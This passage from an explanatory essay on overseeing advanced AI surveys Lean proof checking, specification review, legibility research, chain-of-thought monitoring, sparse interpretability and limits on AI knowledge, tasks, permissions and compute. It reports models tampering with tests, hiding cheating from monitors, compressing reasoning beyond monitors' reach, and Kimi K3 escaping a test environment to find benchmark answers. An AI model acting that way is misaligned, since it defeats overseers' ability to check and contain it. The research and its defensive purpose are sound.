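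Both companies announced the result on 26 October. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were easier to follow but gave somewhat slower algorithms. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out approaches.

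The steps of the control loop happened out of order here. People could judge that the claim was true before they understood why, which made it worth looking for an explanation. Specialists also had to work out the consequences, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. Fortnow points out that the new method doesn't help with other hard problems, such as planning the shortest route through many cities. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover weaker versions of many of the old results from a 1990 conjecture that the new algorithms don't refute.

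Impagliazzo was less pleased than his colleagues. He told AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, which is often worth more than the solution (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). Developers could train models to write more readable solutions, though this might make the models less capable. But a checker like Lean can verify a proof even if people find it hard to read.

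### What a person still has to read

Lean can do this because the part that does the checking, called the kernel, is small and applies fixed rules of logic. The kernel has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to occur in another. The article's main example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read in full, and the organisation that develops Lean reported "full confidence" in it a day after the announcement.

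Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to check that the statement is the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone could write this in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof.

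OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers earlier in October, and Xena Project counts about 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

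This reading was manageable for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The algorithm in OpenAI's Lean proof is slightly slower than the one in its paper, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic kept the file with its formal statement short so that people could check it, and Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements. Other statements are much longer. A reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what Axiom Math's system proved when it verified the classification of finite simple groups.

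Checking code written by an AI also takes some care. A Xena Project post describes how its writer looked at Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. He ran the code in an isolated environment in case it deleted his files, and had to borrow a 96-core computer from Anthropic when his own ran out of memory. But he did not have to be better at mathematics than the system that wrote the proof.

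### Plans and policies

Few subjects suit a weak overseer as well as mathematics. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis said 27 years before anyone refuted it, and a proof's validity depends only on the proof.

Suppose the charity's agent recommends closing two clinics and spending the money on home visits. A program could confirm that the plan fits the budget, and even prove that it will reach more patients if at least 70% of them agree to be visited. But whether 70% will agree depends on the patients. The staff could survey them or try the plan in one town for three months, but a trial in one town won't show what happens when nurses everywhere are short of time. The staff also have to decide for themselves whether it is right to reach more people at the expense of those who relied on the clinics. They have no agreed statement of what a good policy is to compare line by line with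 the agent's version.

Checking the parts that can be checked is still worthwhile, because it leaves the staff more time for the rest. But a persuasive argument can do the most harm in those remaining parts, and a long list of verified figures may make people trust the whole plan more than they should.

### Reviewing specifications instead of changes

Computer programs fall somewhere in between. People can state and test some of what they want from a program exactly, but other requirements exist only in its users' heads. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) proposes that once AI agents write more code than people can review, people should approve a much shorter set of decisions and contracts instead of trying to read every change. These would include which team owns a piece of data and what units it is in. Automatic checks should then compare each change with those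 decisions and contracts.

Gholinejad supports this with a simple model of what happens when an agent relies on project records that have gone out of date. Say that the agent makes r changes a week, each change relies on k records, and each record is out of date with probability s. Reviewers can read c changes a week and catch a fraction d of the affected changes they read. When r is larger than c, the number of affected changes that escape is

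[1 − (1 − s)^k] × (r − cd)

Suppose that each change an agent makes relies on five records, and that 5% of the records are out of date. About 23% of changes will then be affected by at least one out-of-date record. Suppose also that reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the affected ones they read. If the agent makes 100 changes in a week, about 23 are affected, and the reviewers catch 18 and miss fewer than 5. If it makes 1,000, about 226 are affected, the reviewers still catch 18, and 208 get through. Ten times as many changes therefore lets through 46 times as many affected ones, even though the share of changes affected is the same.

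Reducing the share of outdated records to 1% would cut the number that escape to about 45. An automatic check of all 1,000 changes that caught 90% of the affected ones would cut it to about 23. A team could also limit the agent to 100 changes a week, which would keep people in charge of every change but give up most of the benefit of a fast agent.

These rates are illustrative, and Gholinejad reports no measurements of how well the tool he presents works. He does have some evidence that records go out of date. Of 452 popular software projects on GitHub, almost half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that referred to other files by location, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist.

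The proposal gives people a job they could plausibly keep doing as agents improve, because decisions are short and change much less often than code. It also leaves trade-offs about cost and risk with the people accountable for them, even if an agent could predict the consequences better. But the automatic checks are much weaker than Lean's kernel, which rejects any proof with a gap. A check against a list of decisions will pass a harmful change that violates none of them, or one that follows a recorded decision nobody has noticed is out of date. In the first version of Gholinejad's tool, the agent also does the main review itself by following a written procedure, so the quality of the review depends partly on the system people are trying to check.

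## What legibility costs in capability

Legibility is how easily a person, or a weaker system that people trust, can follow and check a system's reasoning or output. Developers can train a system to be more legible, but the training may make it worse at its job, much as Vinge expected strict rules to make a machine less capable.

Researchers disagree about how much legibility reduces capability and whether it has to. Some describe legibility as a tax, meaning that a system people can follow will perform somewhat worse, or cost more to run, than one they can't. Others see it as a by-product of current methods. Today's models learned from human writing and work through problems in ordinary language, so people can read their reasoning without any loss of capability, but further training might remove this legibility. A more hopeful view is that developers could make systems legible without reducing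 capability if they trained for legibility directly.

The evidence is easier to weigh if we separate an AI's output, its reasoning and its internals, since legibility could mean that people can read any of the three. The medical charity's agent produced a forty-page explanation, which is its output. If it also wrote notes to itself while choosing between compounds, those notes are its reasoning. Its internals are the billions of numbers in the network that wrote both. A legible explanation might let the staff confirm that the compound works without learning how the agent found it. The staff would learn more from legible notes, provided the agent relied on what it wrote. Somebody who understood the internals could find out whether it did.

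### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran the first careful test of the idea of a legibility tax on outputs in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used school maths problems, each with one known answer.

The researchers first rewarded a model only for getting the answer right. Its accuracy rose, but it started to solve each question in several ways at once, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct. The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors had judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model itself often got wrong, where people most need to catch errors.

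The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It trains on solutions from the original model and from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and writes several solutions to each problem.
3. The verifier scores the solutions. Any solution that scores no better than the average for its group earns the prover −1.
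4. A solution above the average earns its score if it suits the role, which means a correct solution from a helpful prover or an incorrect one from a sneaky prover. Otherwise it earns minus its score.

A helpful prover whose solution scores 0.8 above the average therefore earns 0.8 if the solution is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. A sneaky prover with the same score earns −0.8 if the solution is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover produces mistakes that are hard to spot, and the verifier trains on them in the next round.

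After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. This surprised the researchers, because they had trained the prover to be clear to a small model, not to people. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model they had rewarded only for correct answers, a difference they called a legibility tax. The sneaky role seems to matter. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, although that pilot study had design flaws.

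Whether legibility is worth the loss in capability depends on how many errors it helps reviewers catch. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time, but its solutions are so hard to follow that reviewers catch only half of its errors. They will accept a wrong answer 2.5% of the time. A more legible model that is right 90% of the time makes twice as many errors, but if reviewers catch 90% of them, they will accept a wrong answer only 1% of the time. Choosing between these models by accuracy alone would therefore lead reviewers to accept more wrong answers. The legible model is better as long as reviewers catch more than 75% of its errors.

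The method worked only when the gap between the two models was neither too large nor too small. It behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two models were the same size, the provers performed well but their solutions were again hard to follow, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the training for each size, so these limits are rough. They do suggest that a supervisor can be too weak for the method to help, as people might be if they were the only judges of a superintelligence.

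The tax may also be smaller than it looked, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to show that it was right. A developer could instead let one model work in whatever way is most effective and train another to turn that work into a clear proof. This suits mathematics, where a proof is valid however it was found and a program like Lean can check even a proof that nobody can follow. It would suit the charity less well, because a clear argument for a compound, written afterwards, might not reveal why the agent rejected the better-known candidates.

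### Reading a model's reasoning

Current reasoning models work through a hard question in ordinary language before they answer it, in a passage called a chain of thought. A second model can read this passage for signs of cheating or deceit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes this as a fragile opportunity for safety and examines what kinds of training and design would spoil it. The clearest danger is models that reason in strings of numbers and never turn them into words, because a monitor would have little or nothing to read.

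In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how useful these passages are. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. The passage only has to contain enough information for that prediction, not describe everything the model computed.

In some tests, the model gets a programming task that cannot be done. If its program passes the automatic checks anyway, the model must have tampered with them, and the monitor has to find evidence of the tampering. Other tests use physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer, and the monitor has to identify one of them in the model's reasoning. Still others change one detail of a question, for example by adding a patient's own guess at a diagnosis, and the monitor has to detect that the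 detail affected the answer.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying two shares:

score = (share of real cases it flags) × (share of other cases it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

Tests that change a detail have to estimate how often the detail caused the model's answer, because nobody can see this directly for a particular answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four possible answers and a hint pointing to one of them. Without the hint, a model that guesses picks that answer 25% of the time. Suppose that with the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that answer 85% of the time. The researchers see only the 25% and the 85%. The 60-point difference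 shows that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of the answers that match it. A monitor therefore gets a full score for catching real cases if it flags at least 71% of those answers, even though the hint actually caused 94% of them.

Monitors that could read a model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning improved their results further. There were exceptions. For instance, when a model changed its moral judgement of a story to agree with the user, its reasoning seldom revealed this.

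OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also estimates what developers give up to make models easier to monitor. The company trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of about a hundred, and compared models of different sizes at the same level of ability in maths, science and coding. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the small model means using more computing power on each answer and accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The comparison ignores any extra time the small model may take, and the company trained each model only once.

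This tax is easier to accept than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, because an organisation can choose when to incur it. The charity could use the small, slow model for decisions that affect patients and the large one for booking laboratory time. It could also question the model about its actions only when something looks odd. OpenAI found that such follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, mostly because of the models' new reasoning and less because of what they told the user.

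### How training could take it away

Even so, nobody designed chains of thought to inform a monitor. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and keeps whatever reasoning helps it get the reward. Guan and colleagues list several ways this could make reasoning harder to read. A reward for brevity encourages a model to compress its reasoning, because ordinary language is not the shortest way to write down a thought. Rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning before it, and a larger model can do more of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down.

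Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then stayed roughly level, with a noticeable dip in the middle of one run. At that scale, ordinary training had not reduced monitorability much. The researchers also deliberately reduced it in a smaller model by rewarding reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. The tests detected the change as the model's chains of thought shrank, until some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

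*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked models through reinforcement learning and found only a weak and variable link between monitorability and capability. This fits neither the view that monitorability reduces capability by a fixed amount nor the hope that more capable models will automatically be easier to monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since reported signs that the reasoning of their newest models is getting harder to monitor.

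*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) divides the problem of monitoring a model's written reasoning into a chain of conditions. The model has to need written reasoning for difficult work, and that reasoning has to be readable and match what the model actually computes. The monitor then has to recognise harmful behaviour in the reasoning, and has to do better with the reasoning than it would by watching actions alone. If a model can do dangerous work without writing anything down, making its writing more readable won't help the monitor detect that work.

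Davies and Bearman examined what the three companies publish and found that none reports a measure for every condition, though at least one company has reported a measure for each. The companies also use their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. OpenAI has released part of its test suite, with code, so that others can use it. Davies and Bearman would also give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and details of a model's design. Without that access, outsiders could not check whether the model depends on the reasoning it writes.

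### Training for readable reasoning

If ordinary training erodes a model's legibility, developers might be able to restore it with further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer.

The model makes several attempts at a question, each with its own reasoning and answer. The training method then works out how probable each answer is given its own reasoning, and compares this with the average over the reasoning from every attempt:

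reward = (1/length of answer) × [log P(answer, given its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer) over all the reasoning)]

Suppose there are four attempts, and the first answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally probable after any of the four pieces of reasoning, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would provide no information about the answer.

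A model could cheat at this by inventing a code, such as writing "banana" before choosing answer B. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing which answers tend to follow a given piece of reasoning. They also train the model without monitors, so it gets no practice at fooling them.

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first made a model's reasoning less legible by rewarding it for keeping the reasoning short, which takes less compute. They measured the loss on a scale adapted from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A language model gives the reasoning two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how easily a person could follow it and one for whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Anwar and colleagues multiplied the two ratings and took the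 square root, so clear reasoning that leaves out most of the argument still scores badly.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

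On MMLU-Pro and AIME, the model answered at least as accurately after the extra training as before it. Its output became longer, reversing between 18% and 28% of the earlier reduction in length. This is the strongest evidence so far for the hopeful view of legibility, although legibility recovered only partially, and least on the competition mathematics.

In a harder test, the researchers started with a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. It cheated 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the extra training, it cheated 26.6% of the time and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest work. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining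 cheating. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised false alarms on about a fifth of honest work.

So a developer can recover much of a model's readability with little loss of capability, at least if the model was readable to begin with. It is less clear how much the method would help with a system whose best ideas can't be stated briefly in human language. That system's reasoning might predict its answers very well and still be incomprehensible to people.

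### Networks with most of their connections removed

Even when a model's written reasoning is clear, the model may have used another process that it never wrote down. Finding out requires understanding the network itself. A language model has a very large number of weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary "dense" model, almost all of the weights are in use, and a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

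Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most of the weights in these models are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the model still did the task well, replacing each removed part's activity with its average. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

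The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records whether the mark was single or double. A later component copies that type from the opening mark to the end of the text. The model could still do the task after the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit, but not after they deleted the circuit itself.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model calculated how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. Overseers would like to predict dangerous behaviour in the same way, by finding the conditions that cause it before they occur.

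When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the model's circuits became simpler but it got worse at predicting code. When they kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and made the network larger, the circuits became simpler and the predictions improved, since a larger network has more ways to arrange the same number of connections. The trade-off between capability and interpretability therefore becomes less severe as networks get larger.

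A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, and they have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Explaining each circuit by hand took them about a day's work, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

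*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the weights left in a sparse model can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. This makes sparse models more informative, but they still need as much compute. Training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, and using it to explain a single important behaviour such as deception, would take less. In an early trial, Gao and colleagues changed the signal for quotation type in a sparse model and made the corresponding change in its dense partner, which became much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark.

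### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people usually assume this trade-off without showing that it exists. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019) urges people to use interpretable models for important decisions. It discusses COMPAS, the secret risk score that the Wisconsin court allowed judges to consult. On data from Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can read these rules, so a defendant can point out if the court has his age wrong.

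Rudin argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. She adds that people who understand a model can find mistakes in it and in its data, so legibility may even improve accuracy. She also distrusts programs that explain an opaque model after the fact. If such an explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead.

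Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of offences. Repeat arrests are hard to predict by any method, so a complicated model has little room to improve on a simple one. Rudin describes image classifiers that are both interpretable and accurate, but none of her examples resembles a general-purpose language model. For those models, the results of Gao and colleagues are evidence that legibility comes with a very large loss of capability. The argument that many models can be equally good is a reason to look for a simple one, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one.

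The objection is therefore strongest for narrow tools. The ranking program makes one kind of prediction from a fixed set of data, so the charity's chemists could try a simple model first and see how much accuracy they lose. If they lose none, they have no reason to accept an opaque model. They can't make that comparison for the agent, because nobody has a simple model that reads the literature, develops a theory of a disease and hires laboratories.

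### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Developers can also narrow the gap by teaching people to understand more. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

Researchers looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that represented ideas about how to play. They kept an idea only if another network could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then worked through puzzles that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

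This is encouraging because the researchers and grandmasters did the work of understanding AlphaZero without making it any weaker. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, which makes it weak evidence, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also discarded every idea that another network couldn't learn, so the study shows that people can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but not what share of them.

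Chess also makes teaching easier because the rules are fixed and a grandmaster who doubts a move can play it out against a strong program within minutes. The charity's chemists might need years to absorb the agent's theory of motor neurone disease, and by then the agent could have replaced it with a better one. Teaching would still be useful for ideas that stay valid for a long time, especially if a few specialists could learn them for everyone else.

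### Guidance for AI agents in 2026

Official guidance has started to recommend legibility but contains little about its effect on capability. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 included it among ten principles for managing AI agents. They distinguish it from auditability, which requires only that somebody can reconstruct what an agent did. A complete log of the charity agent's thousand weekly orders would make it auditable, but the staff might still not understand why it placed them. Under the legibility principle, developers should build displays that explain an agent's plans, its choice of tools and its intermediate steps, and organisations that use agents should choose which decisions are serious enough to flag as they happen. The principle doesn't specify how much performance to give up for this.

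*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, names "legibility versus capability" as one of the tensions that designers have to resolve. Agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read, and training for a particular skill can make their communication less legible without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues warn that developers might accept less legible communication for the sake of capability before they have anything to replace the safeguards that depend on readable reasoning.

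The problem gets worse when agents from different organisations deal with each other. The agents may settle into shorthand because it works, and if no single organisation is in charge, nobody is responsible for keeping the messages readable. Reid and colleagues suggest making agents attach a plain-language justification whenever they hand work over, but concede that the justification may not match the real reasoning. They leave open whether every action needs to be legible, or whether translation tools or separate documents for overseers would be enough.

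For the charity, a separate document might be a standard order form that names the compound, the test, the price and whether any patient is involved. The charity's agent and a laboratory's agent could negotiate in any shorthand, as long as the laboratory did only what the form described. The staff could then refuse a trial on patients without understanding the negotiation. But the form would not show them why the price had doubled or what else the two agents had agreed to.

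## Ways to bound an AI system

The order form limits what the charity's agent can bring about, whether or not anyone can follow its negotiations. Designers can also restrict what information an AI system has, which tasks it covers, which actions it may take and how much computing power it gets. The ranking program, which can only score a fixed library of compounds and runs overnight on an office computer, is limited in all of these ways.

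That program had few abilities to begin with. Many developers now start with a general model and try to remove some of its abilities, which is much harder.

### What the system knows

Developers can keep knowledge from an AI system by leaving it out of the training data or by withholding documents when the system runs. If someone downloads the model's weights and runs them elsewhere, rules in the original software no longer apply, but the model still lacks the knowledge left out of its training.

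This makes the method attractive to companies that publish their weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it in October 2026 on the model Kimi K3.1 Pro. As Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but its hacking ability grew during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

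Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. Each model had three attempts to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It was given the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeded if it made the program run code of the model's choosing. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

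The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which an attacker might hardly notice. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would fail about 57% of single attempts. Given five attempts instead of three, it would solve 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Because real tasks vary in difficulty, it would probably need more than five attempts to do this, but extra attempts take little effort.

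I suspect the effect was small because writing an exploit mostly requires understanding how a program works, and Moonshot wanted a model that could do that. The company also had the modest aim of not releasing open weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. How far the model stays behind that limit depends on the test. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. On another, ExploitBench, it scored 74.7 against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

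A gap in a model's security knowledge also hinders people who defend computers. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. The gap may also be temporary, because anyone with the weights can train the model further on security texts, and K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks.

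Other Chinese companies have taken similar steps. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, while Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. Alibaba gives up the benefits of an open release but can monitor use and add restrictions later, whereas Moonshot had only one chance to decide what knowledge to leave out of its model.

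### Which tasks it covers

A system can know a great deal and still do only one thing. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of translation. A translation program improves with wider knowledge of the world, because a sentence about cricket is easier to translate if you know the game. The program could become better than any human translator and still only translate.

Developers can impose this bound during training, by rewarding a system for only one task, or afterwards, by putting a general model inside software that accepts only one kind of request. The first method is firmer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, cannot write an email, however a user phrases the request. A general model told to discuss only tax keeps its other abilities, and users may find a way to reach them.

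Aguirre explains that when people build a system narrow from the start, they can predict its scope and behaviour even if they cannot predict its results. A chess program's moves can surprise its makers, but it will only play chess. Testers therefore know what to test, and overseers know what kind of mistake to look for. A general model can also surprise people in its scope and behaviour. GPT-4's makers trained it to produce text accurately, and it developed many abilities they had not predicted.

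Microsoft has made task limits part of its public strategy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes it as a set of systems that tend to be specific to one field and have real restrictions on their autonomy, rather than an unlimited entity that acts for itself. Despite the name, a system limited to one field would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, which means far exceeding people in nearly all fields. Suleyman expects this approach to pose less severe containment and alignment problems while delivering almost all the benefits.

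His main evidence is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system tested on difficult cases that *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for its readers to diagnose. MAI-DxO solved 85% of them, while doctors solved about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. That is a striking result for a narrow tool, although the doctors worked without colleagues or reference books. However, MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates other AI models, and the version with the best score used a general model from OpenAI. Its limits come from the software around that model, so the result shows that a tool with a narrow job can be extremely useful, but not that Microsoft could have built it from narrow models.

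The plan also stretches the idea of a specific field. Medicine and clean energy are two of Suleyman's three examples. The third is a companion for everyone that would help its user learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which seems to cover almost any request.

Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people cannot fully control a superintelligence, also recommends narrow tools, such as a system for curing one disease. This fits his view that people can fully verify only very simple programs. A narrow tool is closer to a simple program than a general agent is, because testers can recognise a right answer and list most of the situations the tool will meet. This advantage shrinks as the task grows. Curing a disease involves chemistry, clinical trials and what patients will tolerate, and nobody could list every situation that might arise.

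Some jobs that look narrow need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving. A fairly small AI system can drive reasonably well, but a car that people can trust has to handle situations such as a police officer waving it through a red light, which takes a lot of understanding of the world. As a compromise, he suggests that developers spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system might be superhuman at those tasks, with near-human general ability to fall back on. It would also be easier to repurpose than AlphaFold.

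Aguirre accepts that doing without general systems would delay cures and that some patients would die in the meantime. Tools would help medical researchers enormously, but a successful superintelligence could supply cures sooner. He thinks the delay is worth it because people can still build the more powerful system later if they find a safe way, but they may not be able to undo a disaster.

### What it may do

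An organisation can use permissions to limit what a system can do. The charity could give its agent a read-only copy of the patient database, a bank card with a £500 limit, a password that expires on Friday, or no network connection. These limits work even if nobody understands the agent. The bank would decline a £600 payment whatever the agent's reason for making it, so the card limit also protects against mistakes that nobody foresaw.

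Suleyman would put this kind of limit first. He distinguishes containment, securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which he describes as making it care enough about people not to harm them. LatestLY reported in January 2026 that he had urged companies to prioritise containment before pursuing full alignment, and warned that the rush towards autonomous systems could blur the difference between control and cooperation. The order makes sense because containment limits the damage if a system's aims turn out to be wrong. If the charity has misjudged its agent's aims, containment keeps the loss to £500, whereas a charity that trusted the agent with its whole budget may lose everything before it learns of the mistake.

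Suleyman acknowledges that containment does not solve the problem of a superintelligence. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. Every company and government that built such a system would also have to keep it contained or aligned continually.

Current models already escape environments meant to contain them. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment and finding the answers to a benchmark online. The environment belonged to the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests such systems. Training a model not to misbehave protects even less. In joint British and American tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed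 an average of 17 of the 32 steps in that attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

Permissions also take staff time. If a member of staff needs ten minutes to place an order that the agent could place itself, a thousand orders a week will keep four people busy, and the charity will be tempted to let the agent place the small ones. Some researchers would restrict more than a system's actions. The Scientist AI proposal, for instance, would also remove the system's goals.

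### How much computing power it gets

Unlike limits on knowledge, tasks and actions, a limit on computing power does not require anyone to examine a particular system. People can count the arithmetic operations that go into an AI system without knowing what it has learned, and only a few companies make the specialised chips.

In March 2025, Aguirre proposed capping the total computation behind any AI system's output at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. He estimated that models such as GPT-4 and Claude had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train, so the cap on total computation was higher than any system had reached. A cluster running at the speed cap would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations.

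The second cap addresses speed, the problem of the slowed-down chief executive. Aguirre calculated that a model like GPT-4 needs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as a person does, so the cap would allow at least 10,000 copies to work at human speed. Models that reason at length need far more computation. OpenAI's o3 probably used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations on a visual puzzle that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching the person's speed takes about 10²⁰ operations per second. The cap would have held one such system to about human speed. More efficient models could think faster without exceeding the cap.

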